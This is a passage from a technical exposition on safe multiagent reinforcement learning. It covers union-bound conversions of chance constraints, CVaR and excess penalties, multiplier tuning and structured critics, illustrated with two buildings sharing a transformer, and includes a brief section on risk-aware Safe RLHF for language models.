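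This is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. If the average share of safe steps must be at least $1-\delta/(T+1)$, then the average of the $p_t$ is at most $\delta/(T+1)$. Their sum over the $T+1$ steps is therefore at most $\delta$, and the whole episode is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. Chen and colleagues state this result as their Proposition 1 and credit it to Paternain and colleagues.

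For a 288-step day and δ = 5%, the system may be unsafe for 0.05/288, or about 0.017%, of the time, which is one five-minute step every 20 days.

With discounting, the allowance must also cover the possibility that violations come late. In the worst case described earlier, the expected number of unsafe steps is $\gamma^{-T}$ times the discounted count. If the discounted share of unsafe time is at most $a$, the sum of the $p_t$ up to step $T$ is therefore at most $a/\big((1-\gamma)\gamma^T\big)$. Setting this equal to δ gives

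$$a=\delta\,(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T},$$

which is the allowance that Paternain and colleagues derive for a run that continues after step $T$. To secure the first 100 steps with 95% probability at γ = 0.99, it comes to about 0.00018. This is more than 270 times smaller than the 0.05 that a designer might have entered by mistake.

For episodes that end at step $T$, Mestres and colleagues divide the allowance by $1-\gamma^{T+1}$, the total weight of such an episode. This gives the following allowances for 95% safe episodes.

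| Steps in the episode | Allowed share of unsafe steps, no discounting | Allowed discounted share at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.24% | 0.21% |
| 101 | 0.050% | 0.029% |
| 288 | 0.017% | 0.0030% |
| 1,000 | 0.0050% | 0.0000022% |

Discounting hardly matters over 21 steps, but over 1,000 it makes the conversion useless in practice, because no training run could measure a share that small. Mixing the two columns also weakens the guarantee. If the designer of the 288-step system discounts the violations but keeps the undiscounted allowance of 0.017%, the result of Mestres and colleagues guarantees safety on only about 71% of days instead of 95%.

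### What the stricter limit costs

The union bound is exact only if no episode contains more than one unsafe step. Real overloads usually last longer than one step. An hour-long overload spans twelve five-minute steps, so the bound counts it twelve times. If all overloads last an hour, a joint policy that uses its entire allowance will overload the transformer on about one day in 240, although the owner would have accepted one in 20.

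*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) avoids this by counting only the first violation in each episode. At most one step can be the first violation, so the probabilities for each step add up to exactly the chance that the episode contains a violation. The controller therefore has to remember whether the episode has already been unsafe.

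How much reward does the stricter limit give up? Let $R^\ast$ be the best return of any policy that meets the whole-episode chance constraint, and $\hat R$ the best return under the stricter limit on the average share of safe steps. The return here is the undiscounted total over the episode. In their Theorem 1, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\hat R\ \le\ R^\ast\ \le\ \hat R+\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1} .$$

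The left-hand inequality holds because every policy that meets the stricter limit also meets the whole-episode constraint.

The right-hand bound starts from the looser average limit, which allows a share $\delta$ of steps to be unsafe. Every policy that keeps $1-\delta$ of episodes safe also keeps at least that share of steps safe, so $R^\ast$ cannot exceed the best return under the looser limit. The stricter limit allows a share of only $\delta/(T+1)$, so the two limits differ by $\delta-\delta/(T+1)=\delta T/(T+1)$.

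The remaining term, λ, is the optimal multiplier of the stricter problem. It is the return that would be gained per unit of extra allowance, starting from the strict limit. Each further bit of allowance adds no more return than the one before, so multiplying the whole difference in allowance by λ gives an upper bound on the lost return. Suppose that one more percentage point of unsafe time would add 3 units of daily return, which makes λ = 300. For δ = 5% and 288 steps, the stricter limit then reduces the return by at most 300 × 0.05 × 287/288, or about 15 units a day.

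For long episodes, the bound is close to λδ. The two problems are the same at δ = 0, but the bound does not guarantee that the loss vanishes as δ approaches zero because, as Chen and colleagues caution, λ depends on δ and may rise as the limit gets tighter. Their proof also assumes that the policy class can represent every possible policy. Two buildings that each see only their own state do not satisfy this assumption, so for them the formula is a rough guide. The union bound, however, holds for any joint policy.

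Chen and colleagues measured the loss with a single agent that had 21 steps to reach a goal among five obstacles. They trained it with many penalty weights and tested each policy on 500 episodes. At the same share of safe episodes, policies trained directly on the probability of a safe episode generally earned more reward than policies trained on the share of safe steps. The difference stayed within the bound, though the bound was sometimes much larger than the difference.

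In a simulated lunar landing, the craft had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout, and the target was 95% safe landings. The cumulative constraint produced 89.0% safe landings on average, and two versions of the whole-episode method produced 93.3% and 95.3%. On a car-navigation benchmark, the whole-episode method was safer than the cumulative one and earned nearly twice the return (14.6 against 7.9). But the two methods used different learning algorithms on this benchmark, so the choice of constraint may not explain the whole difference.

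The stricter limit may also be impossible to meet. Paternain and colleagues show that it can be met if some policy keeps whole episodes safe with probability $1-\delta/(T+1)$. For the 288-step day, such a joint policy would avoid any overload on 99.983% of days. If no joint policy satisfies the limit, the measured violation stays positive and λ keeps rising.

### Matching the statement to the harm

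For a single irreversible event, such as a collision or a tripped transformer, the whole-episode chance constraint is usually the right choice. Its meaning depends on the episode's length. If 95% of days are safe, the owner should expect about 18 unsafe days a year. For 95% of years to pass without a trip, the transformer can trip on no more than about one day in 7,000, assuming days are independent.

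Requiring safety over an unlimited period is rarely realistic. Even a constant 0.01% risk at each five-minute step makes a violation within a year almost certain. Cordiano and colleagues show that a chance constraint can hold forever if the probability that the first violation occurs at step $t$ shrinks fast enough as $t$ grows, as in a system that settles at a safe point while disturbances fade. An electrical transformer that faces new weather every day does not settle like this, so its owner has to choose a finite period.

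*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows that the whole-episode constraint can also lead a controller to give up on some episodes, because an unsafe run may score better on the control objective. In their simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely at least 60% of the time. The standard controller sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. When Schmid and colleagues counted only the energy used in safe runs, the average energy used in successful deliveries fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

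That remedy suits crashes, because the battery a drone saves doesn't matter if it crashes, but it suits reversible violations less well. Schmid and colleagues give the example of a building that reaches 26 °C in summer when it should be at 23 °C, which is unpleasant but soon corrected. For such violations, a limit on the share of time spent in violation is enough, preferably without discounting. A whole-episode constraint would count a day with five warm minutes the same as a day that was too warm throughout, and after the first five minutes it would give the controller no reason to cool the building again.

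When damage accumulates, a constraint on its expected value is enough only if the harm also averages out across episodes. If one bad episode can destroy the equipment, the limit has to apply to each episode's total damage.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the difference with an agent that can repeatedly choose to take one unit of damage for one unit of reward, or stop. If total damage must never exceed 5 units, the best policy takes exactly 5 in every episode. If only the expected damage is limited to 5 units, the example's policy continues with probability 5/6 at each turn. This policy also averages 5 units, but about a third of its episodes exceed 5, and about one in 40 reaches 20 or more.

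Keeping to a budget in each episode generally requires a running total. Lu and Yi let their policies depend on the remaining budget. The two buildings don't have this information during operation. They can still meet a limit on the total, but only by being cautious every day, even when most of the budget is unused.

When large violations do disproportionate harm, CVaR is the natural choice. The CVaR of states suits harm that depends on the load at a given moment, such as mechanical stress during a surge. If harm builds up over hours, as with overheating, the CVaR of episode costs is better because it shows whether the overloads are concentrated on a few days.

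Available software may also influence the choice. In 2024, Wachi and colleagues found that the widely used open-source packages mostly covered limits on an expected total, along with some methods for a total that must never exceed its budget. A safety statement written as an average, such as the discounted chance constraint, fits these tools with little change.

The owner can also combine several statements. If the transformer's protection trips at 150 kW, a whole-episode constraint with a tolerance of α = 50 kW can limit the number of days with a trip. A second constraint, with its own multiplier, can cover the smaller overloads by limiting the expected loss of service life.

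## Penalties that bound the probability or the severity of violations

The argument about where the multiplier settles works for any penalty $P(x)$ that can be computed from the state, not just C. If λ settles below its cap, the average of $P$ over the occupation measure is zero or less. A designer can therefore choose $P$ so that keeping this average at or below zero limits whatever the owner cares about. Tabas and colleagues propose one penalty that limits the probability of violations and another that limits their severity. Each takes a one-line change to the training code.

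### Counting violations

To limit the probability, replace C with

$$P(x)=I[C(x)\ge\alpha]-\delta ,$$

where the indicator $I$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The average of an indicator is the probability of the event it marks, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[P(x)]=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(C(x)\ge\alpha\big)-\delta .$$

Once λ has converged, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the probability is at most δ, which is the discounted chance constraint. These two lines are the whole proof of Proposition 6 in the paper.

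The standard penalty accepts the earlier load, which runs 10 kW under the rating for 80% of weighted time and 30 kW over it for the other 20%. With α = 0 and an allowance of 5%, the indicator averages 0.20 and the new penalty averages 0.15, so λ rises. λ keeps rising until it reaches its cap or overloads take up no more than 5% of weighted time.

The new penalty also removes most of the reward for slack. At λ = 40 and δ = 5%, an unsafe step lowers each agent's reward by 38 and a safe step raises it by 2, whether the slack is 1 kW or 50 kW. In episodes of fixed length, the δ in the penalty does not change which policies earn the most at a given λ, because it adds the same amount at every step. It affects only the multiplier update, where it sets how many violations are allowed.

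In code, the condition $C\ge\alpha$ with α = 0 counts a load of exactly 100 kW as a violation, although C = 0 is safe. This makes no difference if the load varies continuously, but two buildings that learn to keep the load at exactly 100 kW would always be counted as unsafe. Using $C>\alpha$ avoids the problem. Penalizing the probability of a violation instead of C also changes the scale of λ, from reward per kilowatt to reward per unit of probability, so a step size that worked for C will usually be far too small.

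### A formula for the average of the worst outcomes

Severity is harder than probability to express as a penalty. A penalty has to be computed from one state at a time, but whether a state belongs to the worst share $s$ of weighted time depends on all the other states the joint policy visits.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this for investment portfolios. Write $(y)_+$ for the positive part of $y$, which is $y$ if $y$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Choose any threshold α and compute

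$$F_s(\alpha)=\alpha+\frac1s\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[(C(x)-\alpha)_+\big].$$

The expectation is the average excess of C over α, with states where C is below α counting as zero. They prove that $F_s(\alpha)$ is never smaller than the CVaR, and equals it when α is the value at risk, $v_s$, the level at which the worst share begins.

The first half takes one line. Let $W$ be the set of states that make up the worst share $s$. C is never more than α plus its excess over α, so

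$$\mathrm{CVaR}_s=\frac1s\int_W C\,\mu\,dx\ \le\ \alpha+\frac1s\int_W (C-\alpha)_+\,\mu\,dx\ \le\ F_s(\alpha).$$

The second inequality holds because the excess is never negative, so including the states outside $W$ cannot lower the total. When α = $v_s$, both inequalities become equalities because every state in $W$ has C at or above α and no state outside $W$ has any excess.

Rockafellar and Uryasev proved it by a different route, which shows what happens when α is wrong. The slope of $F_s$ is

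$$F_s'(\alpha)=1-\frac{\Pr(C>\alpha)}{s}.$$

If C exceeds α for more than a share $s$ of the time, raising α lowers $F_s$. If C exceeds α for less than that, raising α increases $F_s$. The minimum is where the two shares are equal, which is the value at risk. (The proof assumes that no single value of C has positive probability. The inequality above does not need this, as long as $W$ has a share of exactly $s$.)

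They also give an example in which losses were unlikely but large. One portfolio of Japanese shares and options had a 95% chance of gaining at least 205,927, but in the other 5% of cases it lost 1,183,040 on average, almost six times as much.

The penalty follows from the formula. Tabas and colleagues replace C with

$$P(x)=(C(x)-\alpha)_+-\delta .$$

If λ settles, the average excess is at most δ, and putting this into $F_s$ gives their Proposition 8:

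$$\mathrm{CVaR}_s\le\alpha+\frac{\delta}{s}.$$

They write $1-\beta$ for $s$. δ is now in kilowatts instead of being a probability.

A single training run gives a bound for every share $s$, because $s$ does not appear in the penalty. With α = 15 kW and δ = 0.5 kW, the load averages at most 20 kW over the rating in the worst 10% of weighted time, 25 kW in the worst 5% and 65 kW in the worst 1%. The designer needs $s$ only to choose α and δ.

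### Choosing α and δ

For the 80/20 load, the true average is 30 kW over the worst 10% and 10 kW over the worst 40%, so the choice of α matters a lot.

| α (kW) | Average excess over α (kW) | Bound for the worst 10% (kW) | Bound for the worst 40% (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 8 | 70 | 10 |
| 0 | 6 | 60 | 15 |
| 10 | 4 | 50 | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 25 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

For the worst 10%, the bound is 60 kW at α = 0, twice the true value, and exactly 30 kW at α = 30. For the worst 40%, the bound is exact at α = −10, because that share includes time when the load is below the rating. Tabas and colleagues state their result only for α ≥ 0, but the formula holds for any α.

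An exact bound does not make the transformer any safer. The owner first has to choose a limit $b$ for the average over the worst share. Any α below $b$ will then do, with

$$\delta=s\,(b-\alpha).$$

To limit the average overload in the worst 10% of weighted time to $b$ = 20 kW, the designer could use α = 0 with δ = 2, or α = 10 with δ = 1. If λ settles, both choices guarantee this limit, but they allow different policies. Suppose the load is exactly 10 kW over the rating for 30% of weighted time and never over it otherwise. The overload in the worst 10% then averages 10 kW, well within the limit. With α = 10, the average excess over α is zero, so the policy passes. With α = 0, it is 3 kW, which exceeds the allowance of 2, so λ rises and the buildings give up comfort unnecessarily. A poorly chosen α therefore lowers reward, but the safety guarantee still holds.

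It is usually better to set α slightly too high than too low. The slope of $F_s$ is never more than 1, so each kilowatt above the value at risk loosens the bound by at most 1 kW. Below the value at risk, the slope can be as steep as $1-1/s$, which is −9 for the worst 10%, so each kilowatt could loosen the bound by up to 9 kW. If C varies continuously, $F_s$ is flat at its minimum, so small errors in either direction hardly matter.

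Setting α to the value at risk is difficult because the value at risk depends on the final joint policy, which depends on α. Tabas and colleagues first ran their simulation with α = 0, measured the value at risk on test runs of the resulting policy, and used it as α in the real run. For the worst 10%, they settled on α = 0.2 and δ = 0.005, in the units of their simulation, which gives a CVaR bound of 0.25. After training with this penalty, the bound was within 3.7% to 7.6% of the measured CVaR, depending on the critic.

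The same method works for the transformer. After the trial run, we sort the recorded states from highest to lowest C and add up their discount weights until the sum reaches the share $s$ of the total. The value of C at that point is the estimate. If it is above $b$, the trial policy was too lax for the estimate to be used, and α must still be set below $b$. Tabas and colleagues suggest repeating the trial if necessary. They also mention updating α during training, but note that the stability of this approach would need checking.

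### Learning the threshold during training

The method they had in mind comes from *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), which optimises the threshold α along with the policy and λ. This works because the CVaR is at most $b$ exactly when some α satisfies $F_s(\alpha)\le b$. When the CVaR meets the limit, the value at risk is one such α. Searching over policies and thresholds together therefore excludes no acceptable policy, whereas fixing a badly guessed α can.

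The threshold update follows the slope of $F_s$. If more than a share $s$ of the observed outcomes exceed α, α goes up; if fewer do, it goes down. Since δ would have to move with α, the penalty becomes

$$P(x)=\alpha+\frac1s\,(C(x)-\alpha)_+-b .$$

Chow and colleagues update the threshold fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier λ slowest. The threshold therefore practically settles before the policy changes much, and both practically settle before λ changes much. They prove that, under assumptions about step sizes and smoothness, the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy.

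Their method is for a single agent and limits the total cost of an episode, so the agent must keep a running total, which the two buildings can't do. Limiting the CVaR of states doesn't require a running total. Tabas and colleagues kept α fixed because they considered it "not straightforward" to extend the method to several agents. The coordinator could easily compute the update to α, since it sees every value of C during training. But each agent would then be adapting to the other agents and to changes in both λ and α, which the single-agent convergence proof does not cover.

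A compromise is to measure the threshold first and then keep adjusting it. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) set the initial threshold to the value at risk in a warm-up run. After each batch of episodes, they change the threshold by a small step size times the difference between the observed and target shares of episodes that exceed it. If 14% of episodes exceed the threshold and the target is 10%, the threshold rises by 0.04 times the step size.

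However, their multiplier update should not be copied along with it. The update adds the average cost of an episode to the threshold and compares the sum with the limit, whereas the formula adds the average excess divided by $s$ to the threshold. Suppose 95% of episodes cost nothing and 5% cost 100. For the worst 10% of episodes, the value at risk is 0 and the average cost is 50, but the update's sum is only about 5. With a limit of 25, the update would lower λ when it should raise it.

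*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) avoids the threshold in the multiplier update. The algorithm keeps a list of recent episode costs and updates λ with the average of the worst ones. Training the policy requires a critic that learns the distribution of future costs, not only their mean. The paper also compares how different constraints limit the tail. If costs are never negative and the expected cost is at most 25, the worst 10% of episodes can still average 250. A CVaR constraint with the same limit keeps that average to at most 25, apart from estimation error.

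### Optimized certainty equivalents

The pattern of a threshold plus an average is not specific to CVaR. For a loss $Z$, an optimized certainty equivalent is a risk measure of the form

$$\rho(Z)=\inf_{t}\big\{\,t+\mathbb{E}[g(Z-t)]\,\big\},$$

where $t$ plays the part of α and the function $g$ determines how much losses of different sizes count. With $g(u)=(u)_+/s$, this is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. With $g(u)=u$, the threshold cancels and only the mean is left. A function that grows faster than linearly makes one overload of 60 kW count for more than two of 30 kW.

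*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies these measures to the occupation measure, as Tabas and colleagues do, but learns the threshold. For a fixed $t$ and λ, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, so any standard algorithm can solve it. The method runs such an algorithm, updates $t$ and λ by one step, and repeats.

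They also prove that, for one agent, the multiplier method solves the original problem exactly if the best threshold lies in an interval where, for every threshold, some policy meets the constraint with some margin. Nobody knows this interval in advance, so a good starting value still helps in practice. Whether the result holds without this condition is an open problem.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on four simulated navigation tasks. PPO, a standard algorithm, incurred between 38 and 207 violations per episode when trained without constraints. Their method ended with none on any task. The reward fell on three tasks, in one case from 24.3 to 2.6, and rose on the fourth. The comparison did not include a policy trained on expected cost, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from CVaR. In separate tests with a speed limit, the learned threshold matched the intended quantile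 of the robots' speeds, as the theory predicts. Training takes a lot of computation because each update of $t$ and λ needs a nearly optimal policy. The runs took 5 to 18 million steps.

On the navigation tasks, the constrained quantity was either 0 or 1, so CVaR did not measure severity. If the state is unsafe for a share $p$ of the time, with $p$ below $s$, the average over the worst share $s$ is $p/s$, so limiting that average is the same as limiting the probability. To control severity, the designer has to constrain a quantity that measures it, such as kilowatts over the rating.

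### Several limits at once

With several constraint functions $C_1,\dots,C_m$, each can have its own penalty, tolerance, allowance and multiplier. To bound the probability of exceeding any of them with a single penalty, the indicator has to be

$$I\big[\,C_j(x)\ge\alpha_j\ \text{for at least one } j\,\big]=I\Big[\max_j\,\big(C_j(x)-\alpha_j\big)\ge 0\Big].$$

The joint condition that Tabas and colleagues wrote counts only states that exceed every limit at once, but it should count states that exceed any limit. The error did not affect their experiments, which had only one constraint. In code, it would mean writing "all" instead of "any", and the mistake would not be visible in a training curve.

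The designer can also keep separate indicators and make the allowances $\delta_j$ add up to δ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one limit is exceeded is then at most δ. This is stricter than necessary if violations tend to coincide. If two limits are always exceeded together and each has an allowance of 2.5%, violations can occur at most 2.5% of the time, even though the total allowance is 5%. However, each limit has its own λ, so the penalty grows only for the limit that agents exceed too often. With one joint indicator, a voltage violation adds no penalty if the transformer is already overloaded.

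Allowances for the excess penalty also add up, because the largest excess at any moment is no greater than the sum of all the excesses. If every limit uses the same α, the largest C, averaged over its worst share $s$ of values, is at most $\alpha+(\delta_1+\dots+\delta_m)/s$. This bound makes sense only if the constraint functions share a scale, so volts and kilowatts must first be converted, for example into percentages of each limit.

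### What each penalty leaves uncontrolled

The indicator gives the same penalty for any overload, regardless of its size. If a cold evening makes some overload unavoidable, the two buildings incur no extra penalty by drawing their full demand of 120 kW. Training with the indicator can therefore make overloads rarer but larger.

This penalty also does not change as the load approaches the limit. Suppose the two buildings are at their preferred loads of 70 kW and 50 kW, and only loads above 100 kW count as violations. If A cuts 5 kW, the combined load drops from 120 kW to 115 kW and the penalty stays the same. To avoid the penalty alone, A would have to cut 20 kW, which would lower its reward by 20²/12, or about 33. The same cut would lower B's reward by 50. Until λ reaches about 33, neither building gains by acting alone, although from λ = 12 upwards both would be better off if A cut 12 kW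 and B cut 8 kW. Once λ passes 33, A may make the whole cut itself. The excess penalty with α = 0 avoids this problem because, while the load is above the rating, each kilowatt that either building cuts lowers the penalty by λ for both.

Learning is a little easier in real training because policies try actions at random. A slightly lower typical load then makes overloads slightly rarer, and the algorithm can learn from this difference as long as the load sometimes crosses the limit. Lee and colleagues also note that 0/1 constraints make the penalty sparse and the problem harder to optimise.

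One remedy is to start counting violations before the actual limit is reached. In work by He and colleagues, a robot receives a cost of 1 whenever it comes within a "danger distance" of an obstacle, set larger than the collision distance. For the transformer, this would mean setting α = −10 and counting every load of 90 kW or more.

The excess penalty has the opposite weakness, since it limits the size of overloads but does little to limit their frequency. With α = 0 and δ = 2 kW, small overloads can occur at any frequency, and even a load that is always 2 kW over the rating meets the constraint. Large overloads are limited, because by Markov's inequality the load can be 20 kW or more over the rating for at most 2/20, or 10%, of weighted time.

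If α is negative, however, the excess penalty can also enforce a chance constraint. With α = −10 and δ = 0.5, the load's average excess over 90 kW is at most 0.5 kW. Every overload exceeds 90 kW by at least 10 kW, so overloads can take up at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of weighted time. The bound on the CVaR for the worst 5% is −10 + 0.5/0.05 = 0, which implies the same 5% limit. The agents now receive a penalty whenever the load exceeds 90 kW, and the penalty grows with the excess.

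This constraint also rejects some loads that never overload the transformer. A steady load of 91 kW fails, for example, because its average excess is 1 kW. A narrower warning band, with α = −2 and δ = 0.1, also guarantees the 5% limit and accepts any steady load up to 98.1 kW. But it permits overloads of 30 kW for only about 0.3% of weighted time, compared with 1.25% for the wider band and the full 5% for the indicator. Which band reduces comfort less depends on how the load varies, so trying more than one is worthwhile.

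If the owner cares separately about frequent small overloads and rare large ones, it is more direct to use both penalties, each with its own multiplier. This adds a second multiplier to tune, but it makes each allowance easy to interpret.

### The same change in language-model training

The same problem with averages arises in training language models. In Safe RLHF, one learned model scores how helpful a response is, and another gives it a cost for harmfulness, where zero or less counts as safe. Training maximises helpfulness and uses a multiplier to keep the expected cost at or below zero. Very safe responses can therefore offset unsafe ones, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

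Their remedy is to replace the cost with its positive part, the excess penalty with α = 0 and δ = 0. Since this signal is never negative, λ can only rise, so they cap it. With δ at zero, no policy can satisfy the constraint strictly, and they point out that the usual theory behind the multiplier method therefore probably does not apply. A small positive δ would let λ fall again but would allow some harm.

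In the paper's tests on Alpaca-7B, a small language model, the version trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −12.5, far inside the limit, yet the cost model rated 9.4% of its responses unsafe. The version trained with the positive part had 3.9% unsafe responses. On Llama3.2-3B, the share fell from 23.3% to 8.5%. When GPT-4 rated the responses instead, far fewer counted as safe, but the methods ranked in the same order. On Alpaca-7B, it rated 51% of responses safe for Safe RLHF and 72% for the positive-part method. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B was a model released by that method's developers, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

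Later work goes beyond the positive part. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs through stochastic dominance, which compares two distributions at every level instead of only their means. They can control a broad family of risk measures, including CVaR, by weighting the quantiles. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to the reward, where the worst share is the responses with the lowest scores.

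## Running the multiagent training loop

Tabas and colleagues built their modified penalties into a complete training algorithm called constrained multiagent advantage actor-critic (C-MAA2C). The actor is an agent's policy, and the advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the critic had estimated. Unlike an ordinary actor-critic method, C-MAA2C converts the constraint signal, keeps reward and penalty separate in its critic, and updates a multiplier.

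### One pass through C-MAA2C

The algorithm runs one episode with the policies and λ held fixed. At each step, every agent draws an action from its own policy, and the simulator returns the rewards, the next state and the value of C.

Before storing C, the algorithm converts it into the penalty $P$ that matches the chosen safety statement: C itself, the indicator minus δ, or the excess over α minus δ. Both the critics and the multiplier update then use $P$. If the policies were trained on $P$ but the multiplier update still used the raw C, training would again guarantee only the average of C.

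After the episode, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critics expected. Let $V_R^i(x)$ be agent $i$'s estimate of its own future discounted reward from state $x$, and $V_C(x)$ the estimate of the future discounted penalty. (Critics usually leave out the factor 1 − γ, which only changes the scale.) For each step $t$, the algorithm adds up the next κ steps and lets the critic fill in the rest:

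$$G^i_t=\sum_{n=t}^{t+\kappa-1}\gamma^{n-t}r^i_n+\gamma^{\kappa}V^i_R(x_{t+\kappa}),\qquad H_t=\sum_{n=t}^{t+\kappa-1}\gamma^{n-t}P(x_n)+\gamma^{\kappa}V_C(x_{t+\kappa}).$$

Near the end of the episode the sums are shorter. The advantage combines the two surprises at the current λ:

$$A^i_t=\big(G^i_t-V^i_R(x_t)\big)-\lambda\,\big(H_t-V_C(x_t)\big).$$

Suppose building A discharges its battery, and its reward is 3 units lower than expected but the penalty is also 5 units lower. At λ = 2, the advantage is −3 + 2 × 5 = 7, so discharging was a good action. At λ = 0.5, the advantage is −3 + 0.5 × 5 = −0.5, so A should discharge less often.

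Each actor then shifts probability towards actions with a positive advantage:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\eta_\theta\sum_t A^i_t\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(u^i_t\mid x^i_t),$$

where $u^i_t$ is the action that agent $i$ took and $x^i_t$ its own part of the state. Each critic moves $V_R^i(x_t)$ closer to $G_t^i$ and $V_C(x_t)$ closer to $H_t$ by reducing the squared differences.

The multiplier comes last:

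$$\lambda\leftarrow\min\Big\{\lambda_{\max},\ \max\Big\{0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^tP(x_t)\Big\}\Big\}.$$

In short episodes, the weights in this sum add up to much less than one. For 25 steps at γ = 0.99 they add up to 0.22, so λ moves less than a quarter as fast as it would if they added up to one. λ can still settle at the same values, but it may not reach them before training ends.

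A single episode also gives a noisy estimate of the average penalty. Averaging over more episodes helps only if they are recent. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, reports that the multipliers overshot when they were updated frequently from a large store of samples, many of them from earlier versions of the policy.

The step size for λ also needs care. In one of Shmueli and Shperberg's tests with a tight limit, λ rose too slowly to enforce it. A step size ten times larger met the limit but earned less reward. In simulated battles, they also tried fixing λ at five times the level at which cost and reward have equal weight, and the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

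### What each agent needs to know

For the two buildings, the algorithm uses the following information.

| Part of the system | During training | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Building A's policy | A's own state | A's own state |
| Building A's critic | The state of both buildings, A's reward and the penalty | Nothing; the critic is switched off |
| Multiplier update | The penalty at every step of the episode | Nothing; λ no longer has any effect |

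A never needs B's reward, so B's occupants can keep their bill and comfort preferences private. A's critic needs B's temperature and battery charge, but in a simulator these do not have to be real measurements.

The future penalty depends on the joint policy, so $V_C$ is the same for every agent. Each agent in C-MAA2C still learns its own copy, though one shared network would work as well with less computation.

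### Why a moving multiplier spoils value estimates

An ordinary critic would learn one number for each state, the future augmented reward $r-\lambda P$. Whenever λ changes, that number becomes wrong, even if the agents' behavior hasn't changed.

Suppose that on a cold evening the future reward is −10 and the future penalty is 8. At λ = 2 the state is worth −10 − 16 = −26. If λ rises to 3, the state is worth −34, but the critic's estimate stays at −26 until it is trained on new episodes. On a mild night with a future penalty of −5, the same rise in λ leaves the critic's estimate 5 units too low. These errors favor the wrong actions, because just after λ has risen to discourage overloads, the critic overvalues states that lead to overloads.

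The remedy follows from the fact that expectations add. For a fixed joint policy,

$$V^i(x,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r^i_t-\lambda P(x_t)\big)\,\Big|\,x_0=x\Big]=V^i_R(x)-\lambda V_C(x).$$

On the right-hand side, λ appears only as the factor multiplying $V_C$. If the critic learns $V_R^i$ and $V_C$ separately, it can combine them using the current λ, and the value of the cold evening drops to −34 at once. Tabas and colleagues call this a structured critic. It corrects only for changes in λ. When the policies change, both estimates go out of date and need new data, as in any actor-critic method.

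The formula comes from a single-agent paper, *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018). They still trained one critic on the penalised reward, and kept it accurate by updating the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. On six simulated robots with a 25% limit on average motor torque, the average ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, with three robots slightly over the limit.

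How much does the separation help? Proposition 9 in the paper by Tabas and colleagues gives an estimate. Suppose λ varies randomly around a fixed mean with variance $\sigma_\lambda^2$, and write $\Delta$ for its distance from the mean at a given moment. A critic that doesn't know λ can learn the average signal, but the remaining part, $\Delta\cdot P(x)$, is noise to it. The mean square of that noise is

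$$\sigma_\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[P(x)^2]=\sigma_\lambda^2\,\big(\sigma_P^2+\bar P^2\big),$$

where $\bar P$ and $\sigma_P^2$ are the mean and variance of the penalty. This is the most that a structured critic can take off the mean squared temporal-difference error, which is the mismatch between a critic's estimate for one state and the reward plus its estimate for the next.

In the 80/20 load example, with C as the penalty, the mean of $C^2$ is 0.8 × (−10)² + 0.2 × 30² = 260. If λ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean squared error falls by up to 0.25 × 260 = 65, which corresponds to a typical error of about 8 units per step. The reduction is small if λ is steady or the penalty is close to zero everywhere.

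The bound gives only the maximum saving because errors in $V_C$ are also multiplied by the change in λ. The full saving requires an accurate $V_C$, and a very poor one could make the structured critic worse than the ordinary one. In real training, λ also drifts in one direction for long periods and the policies respond to it, so the random variation in the proposition is only a rough model.

Another option is to give λ to an ordinary critic as an extra input. Such a critic also became accurate in a small test with a fixed policy and a random λ. But Tabas and colleagues point out that its accuracy is not guaranteed at values of λ it has not seen, and λ reaches new values throughout training.

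Separate reward and cost estimates are now common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a reward critic and a cost critic as the usual arrangement in safe actor-critic methods. Shmueli and Shperberg use one network with two outputs, for the same reason as C-MAA2C. They also rescale the reward and cost advantages to the same spread before combining them, so their λ is no longer a penalty per unit of cost and can't be compared with one from C-MAA2C. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also use the separate estimates after training, to test one trained model at a range of multipliers.

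### The two-agent experiment

Tabas and colleagues tested both ideas on two simulated particles moving in a plane. Each agent earns more reward the closer it gets to its own landmark. The constraint function is the sum of the coordinates of both positions, so whether one agent's position is acceptable depends on where the other is. The landmarks lie outside the safe region, so the agents cannot reach them and remain safe.

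The experiment paired each critic, ordinary and structured, with either C or a modified penalty. Each of the four combinations had five training runs.

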